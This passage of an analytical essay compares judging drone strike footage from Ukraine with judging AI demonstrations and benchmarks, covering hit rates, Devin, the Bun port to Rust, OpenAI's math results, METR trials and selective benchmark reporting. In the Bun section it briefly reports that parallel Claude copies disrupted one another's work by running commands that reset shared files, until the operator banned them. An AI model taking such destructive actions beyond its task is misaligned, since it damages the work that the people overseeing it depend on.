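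The most important bias is that artillery hits are less likely to be recorded than drone hits. A gun crew needs a drone overhead to film its hits and, until recently, earned no points for filming them. OSW (2025) credits drones with nearly 85% of the targets destroyed at the front. If a drone hit is three times as likely as an artillery hit to enter the records, the odds formula reduces 85% to 65%. That happens to match the RUSI estimate, but the factor of three is a guess.

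Late in 2025 Ukraine began extending the points for filmed strikes to artillery. As this gives gunners a reason to film, the bias toward drones should shrink, which by itself would lower drones' apparent share of strikes. But the ministry put that share at about 90% by July 2026, five percentage points above the earlier figure. If the two figures measure the same thing, which isn't certain, drones' real share probably rose by more than five percentage points.

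Casualty estimates don't settle the matter. OSW attributes 70% to 80% of Russian casualties to drones, and Jajcay, who has little reason to exaggerate their effect, thinks a claim of 60% to 70% of all casualties is "probably broadly accurate". Molloy states early in the study that drones inflict about 80% of casualties and later that artillery still causes the majority, which can't both be true for the same period. Most recent estimates favour drones, but drones often find targets for artillery, so even a perfect record would have to split some of the credit arbitrarily.

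### Cables, automatic guidance and countermeasures

Jajcay's biggest problem was jamming, and a drone controlled through a cable can't be jammed. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented Russian fibre-optic drones at the front in March 2024. By January 2026 both sides typically flew them 15 to 25 km, according to Molloy, who also mentions later reports of 40 to 50 km. Because these drones don't need a clear radio path, they can fly along a corridor or down into a basement. Crews also land them beside a road to wait for a vehicle.

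His figures give an idea of how much a cable could have helped. Enemy jamming, friendly jamming and interference stopped 37% of the team's sorties. Excluding those, the success rate was 43 out of 63, or 68%. Cables probably couldn't have raised his team's rate above that, because they cause other failures. They snag on trees, limit how sharply the drone can turn and make it harder to fly. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, fibre-optic drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns.

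Fibre-optic drones also cost about twice as much in Jajcay's time. At $1,000 each and a 68% hit rate, a hit would cost nearly $1,500, compared with about $1,160 for the ordinary model. The cable would therefore be worth buying where jamming is heavy, but not where it is light. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that the price of a 50 km spool has since risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which hurts Russia more because it relies more heavily on cables.

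The other remedy is machine-vision software. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes drones that can store an image of their target and home in on it after losing contact with the pilot, even if the target moves. In the versions it examined, a person still had to choose the target. An analyst in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* says that AI on these drones is mainly meant to overcome jamming, and that developers turned to cables because they were much simpler.

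Pilots have been less enthusiastic than manufacturers. A weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that its pilots would never use such a lock while they still had a video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It worked better against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines. But the software's main use is after the feed is lost, so it shouldn't be judged against a pilot who can still see the target. A better test would compare how often drones hit after losing their signal, with and without the software, but none of these accounts includes such a count.

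By May 2026 the Ukrainian Azov Corps had released footage of a more capable drone, the Hornet, hunting supply vehicles up to 160 km behind the front. The Hornet can attack targets partly on its own. The footage shows that Hornets could find trucks at that distance, but not how many failed on the way.

Defences have improved at the same time. Russian positions and vehicles now have nets, cages and small jammers, and Ukraine's interceptor drones destroy large numbers of Russian drones before they reach their targets. Jamming remains patchy because FPVs now use a wide range of frequencies and neither side has enough jammers to cover them all. Bad weather also still limits drones, and in November 2025 several days of dense fog near Pokrovsk let a column of Russian vehicles advance when drones would normally have destroyed it. Jajcay's 43% is already old, and a success rate from one place and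 season may be badly out of date a few months later.

### Should NATO armies rely on drones?

Jajcay's answer is no. He would first give NATO troops good mortars and plenty of ammunition, and he would buy purpose-built loitering munitions for the rare precision strike. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, the airpower researcher Justin Bronk also argues against relying on drones, although he accepts that they are the main cause of Russian losses of troops and vehicles in Ukraine.

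Bronk argues that Russia has the best defences against drones in the world and keeps improving them, because Ukraine's shortages of other weapons let Russia concentrate on that threat. If NATO relied on drones, he argues, it would be attacking where Russia is strongest. He thinks it would do better to build on its strength in the air, since a guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy a command post or warehouse once aircraft can get close enough to drop it. He also points out that Ukraine, a world leader in drones, was still slowly losing ground in the summer of 2025.

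Later events have weakened that last point. By spring 2026 Russia's advance had largely stalled. It took only 141 square kilometres in April, according to a Ukrainian monitoring group, while Ukraine's defence minister claimed more than 35,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded. Drones were responsible for much of this, but Russia had also lost access to the Starlink satellite network and was struggling to recruit drone pilots. Kofman still described the two sides' drone forces as roughly equal at the tactical level that spring. The stalemate is evidence that drones can help to hold a front, but not that they could replace artillery in an army trying to advance.

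His point about combined effects is stronger. Russian troops spread out partly because artillery, rockets and glide bombs would kill them if they gathered, and minefields limit where they can go. Drones then pick off small groups and single vehicles. Without the other weapons, the Russians could choose tactics that work better against drones, such as massing more armour behind heavy jamming. The drones' 60% to 70% share of losses was measured with those weapons in use, so NATO can't infer from it what drones would achieve without them. The same difficulty came up when people tried to divide the credit for Azerbaijan's victory between drones and infantry.

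Molloy takes a much more favourable view and urges Australia and its allies to adopt drones quickly, arguing that an army unable to field them in large numbers will be at a decisive disadvantage. But Molloy also says that drones can't hold ground and haven't removed the need for artillery, armour and infantry. Molloy and Bronk therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want drones alongside other weapons and better defences against them. They disagree about spending. Molloy would shift money from a few expensive platforms towards many cheap ones, while Bronk would put aircraft and long-range fires first and use drones to help them get through.

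The evidence from Ukraine supports adding drones to artillery much more strongly than it supports replacing artillery with them. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they used FPVs very inefficiently because they lacked alternatives. They could see far more targets than they could hit. An army with plenty of shells could use its drones for the jobs that shells do badly, and would probably get more out of each one. It would still need a lot of drones, because a few hundred that fail two times out of three won't do what Ukraine's millions have done.

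### Which beliefs changed

The belief that an FPV drone usually hits its target, which the videos encourage, has held up worst. A better guess for radio-controlled drones in 2024 is that between one in five and two in five hit their target, and fewer still destroyed an armoured one. The claim that any tank within range of a $500 drone will be destroyed also looks weaker, though a crew can still expect up to a dozen hits in one operation. Automatic guidance has so far helped pilots in particular circumstances more than it has replaced them.

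Estimates of drones' combined effect rose as the war went on. In February 2024, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* concluded that drones had changed the war but not revolutionized it, partly because most were small and had only local effects. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. A year later drones were causing most of Russia's equipment losses, and by 2026 medium-range models were attacking depots, command posts and air defences up to 200 km behind the front. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved supplies at least 100 km behind the front, where it had once kept them 60 to 80 km away. The effects are no longer local, though whether they count as a revolution depends mostly on the definition.

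Someone who learned in 2024 that most FPV drones miss, and therefore discounted the weapon as a whole, would have made a worse forecast than someone who believed the videos. The miss rate was right, but the forecast also depended on how many drones Ukraine would be able to build.

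## Judging AI demonstrations by attempts, help and conditions

An AI company that publishes a demonstration is in much the same position as a drone unit that posts footage of a strike. The company knows about the failed attempts, chose the conditions, and gains if viewers are impressed, since a good demonstration can bring in customers and investors. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made a common complaint about AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

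But AI differs from drone warfare in ways that mostly make it easier to judge.

### Where the comparison with drones breaks down

Nobody can refight the Nagorno-Karabakh war with better air defences, but anyone with access to a released model can give it the same task 50 times and count the successes. Outsiders can therefore estimate the success rate that the publisher left out. They can't do this with an unreleased model, such as the one that produced the mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026. Retesting a released model can also be difficult, because companies continually update them. Mossel (2026) points out in *The Refutability Gap* that even the team that reported a result may therefore be unable to reproduce it.

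AI systems also improve within months, so a genuine success stays useful as evidence for much longer than a failure rate does. If a model could do a task in March, its successors in September usually can too, and they may easily do tasks that it failed. Google's film of December 2023 misleadingly suggested that people could talk to Gemini about whatever their phone's camera was pointing at. Viewers who dismissed the film were right about the product at the time, but by the spring of 2025 people could use Gemini this way.

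The third difference is that drone hit rates go out of date as the enemy adapts, while a conjecture is just as hard after a thousand failed attempts. Translating a program from one language to another doesn't get harder with failed attempts either. The comparison with war is much closer when people are trying to stop the system, as when an AI model attacks a defended computer network.

### Questions to put to a demonstration

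The four questions from the howitzer and Gemini videos still apply, but AI demonstrations need a more detailed list:

1. How many attempts were there? The count should include abandoned prompts and model versions as well as repeated runs.
2. Who chose the task, and when? A task that an outsider picked beforehand is better evidence than one that the company picked after trying several.
3. What did a human do? Even a short hint, like the Gemini team's "it's a game", can make a task much easier.
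4. What did the publisher edit? Cuts may remove only waiting time, or they may remove wrong turns.
5. What did it cost? The total should include the failures.
6. Can outsiders inspect the output?

Outsiders who can inspect the whole output depend much less on the company's answers to the other five questions. Coding agents are a good example, because early viewers had only a video and later ones had all the code.

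### Devin in 2024

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin doing an Upwork freelancing job that involved a computer-vision model for spotting road damage. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The customer had asked for instructions for running the model on a cloud server, but Devin didn't deliver them. Some of the bugs Devin appeared to fix were in files it had written itself.

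Devin did real work in the video, including writing and debugging code with little supervision, which was unusual in early 2024. But Cognition had chosen the job, so the video didn't show how well Devin would do on jobs that other people chose.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, published in January 2025 by three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI, reports failures as well as successes. In an early job, Devin successfully copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. Over 20 tasks, however, the researchers counted three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. The success rate was 15%, or 30% if all the inconclusive results are counted as successes. With only 20 tasks, three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. The researchers also found no pattern in which tasks worked, so a customer could not pick out the kind of job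 Devin was good at.

Their test was a fair correction to the video, but 15% is no longer a useful estimate for coding agents.

### Bun in 2026

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, with Anthropic's model Claude writing the code. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The port took 11 days from the first commit, or saved change, until Sumner merged it into the main version of Bun.

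Sumner had an interest in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. He discloses all of this at the top of the post and answers most of the questions above in unusual detail.

Claude wrote the code, but the human contribution was large. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to patterns in Rust. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in loops where one copy wrote code and at least two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. For example, about two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to disrupt one another's work with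 commands that reset shared files, so he banned those commands. The port used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

Outsiders can check Sumner's result because the code and its history are public, and anyone can run the new version. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an independent reconstruction from the commit history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust, while Sumner gives 1,009,272 added lines. Willison (2026) checked Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the new Bun in Claude Code, its coding tool. He searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet.

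We also know something about the publication rule. According to Willison's link blog (2026), Sumner had been publicly promising the post since 9 May, five days before the merge. Much of the port was working by then, but he made the promise before all the tests had passed.

Claude had the important advantage of a complete working program to copy and a very thorough way to check the copy. On one platform alone, Bun's test suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked on both the old and new versions. Every test passed before the merge, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed.

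The port is therefore excellent evidence that one expert with Claude could translate a very large program in under two weeks. It's weaker evidence about building something new from a vague description, where nobody has written the tests. It also doesn't show how often such ports succeed, because Anthropic or its customers may have abandoned others we never heard about.

### When one success is enough

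One success is enough to show that something is possible, so a single original theorem by an AI refutes the claim that AI can't do original mathematics. *About FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls recent results "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of a result that readers can verify without knowing how it was produced. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes establishes the theorem, even if the model failed 10,000 times first, a human helped a lot, or the company that ran the model is untrustworthy.

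The kernel checks only the formal statement, so a person has to confirm that it expresses the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against substitutions by comparing each submission with a trusted copy of the statement, and they reject any proof that adds an assumption. A short statement is easier to check by eye. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page OpenAI paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick.

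About six weeks later, the Riemann hypothesis itself, which puts all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line, was proved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. How much of the work each did is an interesting question about AI, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

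We can't use any of this to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next problem. To do that, we need the number of attempts, and OpenAI's October release is unusual in giving a figure.

### The attempts behind OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised estimates of the computing used and statistics on the number of problems attempted. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results were full solutions and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

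| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row mostly reflects how many proofs OpenAI had formalised by then, and the company said it would add more. The second row best answers the question most people have in mind. These were open problems, which nobody had solved, so a 6% success rate is not as poor as it would be for a drone.

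Outsiders had been guessing at such a figure for weeks. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, a mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried "something like 500 problems", which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. All three rates may be accurate, since the problems and perhaps the models were different, but someone who had heard only one would have had a very different impression of the technology depending on which it was.

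Humans seem to have helped little during the runs. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Readers can only partly check this, because the company released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems. If it left out those that looked hopeless, the success rate would be lower on someone else's list.

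The cost estimate should also include failed attempts. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That covers only the successful attempt. OpenAI made about 17 attempts for each full solution, so if the failed attempts used as much computing, each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 in total. This is still very cheap for a solution to an open problem. But OpenAI also said that the zeta function result didn't come from its standard procedure, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the most impressive result in the collection.

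Adamczewski and Bloom took the opposite approach and chose the problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open there. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and no human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

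The gap between 3% and OpenAI's 6% could have arisen without any exaggeration by OpenAI. Bloom's list was probably harder, the models had to write every proof in Lean, and OpenAI used an internal model. A true success rate of 6% could also easily produce only two successes in 68. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the Lean requirement may make their scores substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The experiment gives a success rate under conditions that anyone can reproduce, but AI has improved since it was run.

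### How much should AI companies disclose?

Mossel argues that many claims about AI reasoning aren't properly scientific, because outsiders can't refute them. Readers don't see the failed attempts, so they get an exaggerated idea of what the model can do. They also don't see what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but no AI, so they can't evaluate a claim that AI has sped up research.

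Mossel proposes that four things should be public before a discovery credited to an AI system counts as scientifically valid:

- the exact code used to train the model;
- the full training data, in searchable form;
- the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that it learned in training);
- the complete record of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

These requirements are both too strong and too weak. Anyone can try to refute a machine-checked proof without the model's weights, and no leading AI company is likely to publish all its training data. Searchable data would help to show whether the model had copied its answer, but a famous open problem had no complete solution to copy. The model may still have combined known ideas, as mathematicians do. The requirements are too weak because the record that led to a discovery can leave out every failed attempt, and the absence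 of failed attempts is one of Mossel's main complaints.

The fourth item is the most useful, and a company could extend it with little effort by publishing the list of problems before attempting them, then reporting the result, cost and human help for each. OpenAI's October release did part of this by giving the total number of problems.

Mossel praises one experiment for coming close to this. In 2025 Google DeepMind and a team including Tao tried an AI system on 67 research problems that they had selected in advance. Mossel objects that they didn't report the full history of prompts and failures, or the total computing used.

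### Counting solutions on a list of famous problems

Suppose AI companies try thousands of obscure problems and announce the few that turn out to be easy. The announcements would all be true but would still give a false idea of how much of mathematics AI can do. Bloom made a similar criticism of early AI solutions to Erdős problems, many of which mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived interest in them.

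djbinder's count answers this charge. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and asks how many of the top 100 have fallen. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 did, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The method works because the companies don't control the denominator. An easy problem that nobody discusses doesn't get onto the list, even if a company announces that it has solved it, and a famous problem that no model has solved stays on the list as unsolved. Hidden attempts can't inflate the count either, since each solved problem counts once, whether it took one attempt or 1,000.

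We can also compare the count with a baseline. If fewer than 32 of these problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, the old pace was less than one a year, or less than half a problem every six months. The recent pace of 32 in six months is about 70 times faster. AI may have contributed little to some of the 32, but at the old pace human mathematicians working alone would have solved at most one of them.

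djbinder found no support for the objection that AI mainly succeeds on problems where it can search for a counterexample, which takes persistence more than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The list is independent of the companies, but djbinder published it after most of the solutions had appeared. A count of mentions that included papers about the solutions would rank solved problems higher. The effect is probably small for problems that were already famous, and other rankings provide a check. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has AI models judge which of two problems is more important. Leech and colleagues count proofs for 90 of those 500 (18%) in OpenAI's October release alone. In computer science, Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems that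 were open on 1 January 2026 and estimates the probability that each now has a public solution. Fixing a starting date and admitting that some cases are uncertain are both sensible precautions.

We can't calculate a success rate per attempt from the count. The 32 solutions may have taken 100 attempts or 100,000, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the other 68 problems they have seriously tried. If they haven't tried some of them, the models may already be able to solve more than 32. But the companies want to solve famous problems and probably spend far more on them than a working mathematician could spend on an ordinary one.

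The count also mixes solutions by AI alone with solutions by people who had extensive AI help. It is a poor basis for extrapolation because the remaining 68 problems are presumably harder on average, while the models attempting them keep improving.

### Trials of ordinary use

A demonstration shows what a system did on a task that someone chose to show. Employers and policymakers more often want to know how much AI affects people's everyday work, and the best evidence for that is a randomised trial.

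The best-known example is a study by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 they recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%.

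The trial was more informative than a demonstration because the researchers counted every task in the sample, including the dull ones and the ones where AI got in the way, and measured how the work went without AI. It also gave reason to distrust testimonials, since the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work even after doing it. But the result applied to people who knew their code extremely well and were using the tools of early 2025.

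METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

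Withholding tasks from a trial can hide some of AI's benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving 25% overall. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 17%. The participants didn't intend to make AI look weak, but their choice of tasks had that effect.

Other trials have had similar problems. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had worked on studies of how AI affects human performance. A company may update the model halfway through a study, so that early and late participants use different systems. People in the control group may use AI anyway, because so much ordinary software now includes it. Trials can also be published selectively. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, the experts didn't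 expect three to ever be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Trials and demonstrations can still be used to check each other. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust a programmer's guess about time saved. But even if Sumner overestimated the work tenfold, it would have taken one engineer more than three months, and the port took 11 days. An error as large as the one METR found couldn't explain that difference. The large saving on this port is therefore convincing, but the average saving on a programmer's ordinary tasks could still be much smaller.

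## Judging benchmark scores that a company selects

Randomised trials take months, so most comparisons between AI models rest on benchmark scores, which usually come from the company that built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for that model, has 40 rows of these scores.

A benchmark seems to supply the missing denominator, because a score of 88% on 100 tasks also reveals 12 failures. But a company can still raise the score it publishes by choosing:

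1. which variant of the model to submit;
2. how many attempts to allow at each task;
3. which harness to put around the model;
4. which benchmarks to announce.

A company can make all four choices without publishing a false number. Some of these choices also help show what a model can really do, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would be a mistake.

### The best of 27 variants

In the best-known case of choosing among variants, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in one month of 2025 while preparing to release its Llama 4 models (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Visitors to the Arena vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. The organisers let a few large companies test many variants at once and withdraw the scores they didn't like.

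Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the Arena. They began asking questions in November 2024 because the Arena seemed to show users one of those models too rarely. They believe their questions helped prompt a public policy the next month, in which the Arena committed to showing models at a consistent rate. Afterwards they still saw unequal rates and many models under private aliases. In their paper, they asked the Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company.

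The version of a model on the leaderboard could also differ from the one available to the public. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that each score is the true level plus independent, normally distributed luck. The typical size of that luck is the standard error. If the company picks the best of the 27 scores, that score will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high.

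Variants of one model usually resemble one another, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of r, we can split each score's luck into a part that all the variants share, with a fraction r of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − r. Picking the best variant can't exploit the shared part, because it raises or lowers every score equally. The expected inflation therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

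| Correlation between variants | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The figures are in standard errors. On a benchmark with a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of 27 variants would score about 5 points too high if the variants were independent, and about 2.5 points too high if they had a correlation of 0.75. The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, and less than doubles when that number goes from 5 to 27.

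On the Arena, each variant collects its own votes, so one variant's luck is probably close to independent of another's. On a fixed benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions, so questions that happen to suit one variant will tend to suit the others.

The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good. In practice some will be better, so picking the highest score partly selects for quality. If true quality varies as much as luck does and the luck is independent, the winner will score 2.8 standard errors above the average variant, and half of that advantage will be real. AI companies have to choose among variants somehow, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the one that scored best. But publishing its winning score is a problem, because luck inflates that score and a new test on fresh questions would remove the inflation.

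### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the lead over a rival by the lead's standard error, and call the result z.
2. Assume that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. (This is the hardest case for the company, because worse variants would be less likely to produce a lucky lead.)
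3. Find the chance that the best of k such variants would show a lead of at least z.
4. Find the largest k for which that chance is no more than 5%.

The chance in the third step is the average of 1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r))^k over the possible values of G. The published lead, measured in standard errors of a single score, is m, and G is the luck that all the variants' leads share, including the rival's luck. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. For a given G, Φ raised to the power k is the chance that all k variants fall short of that lead, so 1 minus this is the chance that at least one reaches it.

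The answer depends on r, the correlation between variants, which outsiders can't observe either. Yang and Chen therefore plot the number of variants at which the lead still holds against r. Here r must be the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. A family of 20 near-copies and one very different model would have a high average correlation, but the different model still gives the company another chance at a lucky score.

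Yang and Chen's main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. Its lead had a z-score of 2.61. A single variant no better than the rival would produce such a lead about 0.45% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 11 such variants would do so is at most 5%, however they were correlated. The 5% limit also holds for 13 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.42, and for 17 if the correlation is at least 0.56. For 27 variants, the correlation must be at least about 0.69, or 0.85 after a stricter adjustment that accounts for Yang and Chen having to estimate some of the inputs from the winner's own results.

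The correlation is hard to determine, even with all the data. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics questions. Over all the individual answers, the typical correlation between two variants was about 0.90. But the ranking used the average of the two benchmark scores, for which the correlation was only 0.46. Nearly all of the luck in that average came from the smaller mathematics set, where the variants differed more. By the table above, using 0.90 would underestimate the best-of-27 inflation by more than half.

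The figure also depends on what the analysis treats as random. The general-knowledge questions come from 57 subjects, and when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects as randomly drawn, the correlation for the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

Hidden variants are a secondary problem for most of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen checked all 394 leads of one model over the next in the ranking, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. The median z was 0.17, well below the 1.64 that the ordinary test requires. Of the three leads that passed, one would lose its support if there were as few as three hidden variants. Another, with a z of 3.26, would keep its support with 27 hidden variants under the method that makes no assumption about correlation.

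This doesn't mean the whole ranking was noise. With 395 models in one table, neighbours are bound to be close, but first place could still be clearly better than 50th. The audit also mostly covers small differences between openly available models, and the number 27 comes from another leaderboard.

A more serious limit is that the method assumes a fixed set of variants. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that studies the results and then trains new variants to do better on the same test, which is a fairly natural way to develop a model. The curve can therefore be too lenient, so failing it is stronger evidence against a lead than passing it is evidence for one.

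### Right once or right every time

A company can also report the best of several attempts by a single model. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A model that solves the task 90% of the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding on all 16 attempts. Someone who sees 81% for the first model and 19% for the second could easily prefer the weaker model.

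OpenAI published both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

Sol's result shows why we can't apply the pass@k formula to a benchmark average. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It solved only 69%, so its failures must cluster on tasks it can hardly ever do. Similarly, sending six small drones against a jammed target doesn't help much.

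OpenAI didn't say how often Astra solved a task on all four attempts, but we can work out a range. If 88.0% is the average over four attempts, Astra solved between 54% and 84% of the tasks every time. The low end applies if tasks with mixed results usually had one failure, and the high end if they usually had three. A reader who remembers only 99.2% could badly overestimate the model's reliability.

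*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions.

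A 3% error rate looks negligible in a launch post, but it can explain much of that ten-point fall without any hidden weakness in the models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

In the main comparison by Kelly and colleagues, each of the 12 models succeeded at least once in four attempts on 98.5% to 100% of families, but the share on which a model succeeded consistently ranged from 19% to 92%. Counting the best of four attempts made weak and strong models look nearly the same, as in the earlier example of the 5% and 50% systems with 100 attempts each.

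Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so the set isn't a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how consistently models answer easy questions without pictures.

The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognise a success. If a model is searching for a mathematical proof and Lean can check each attempt, pass@16 is the right measure, because the failed attempts waste only computing time. If the model is sending payments from a customer's account, pass@16 is unsuitable because it ignores failures that matter to the customer.

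Even the score for a single attempt can vary. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) ran about 100 simple tests on leading models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three models often swapped places from one day to the next. With so few tests, a couple of changed answers can reorder the top models, so a company that publishes its best day's result can gain a place or two without improving its model.

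### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The harness can matter more than any of this. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported both that score and a much lower one, 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The disagreement over how to run the test had begun in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8%. OpenAI looked through Sol's games for an explanation and found two in the official harness, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000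 characters, so Sol gradually lost the record of its moves too.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and had the model summarise the history when it got too long (known as compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

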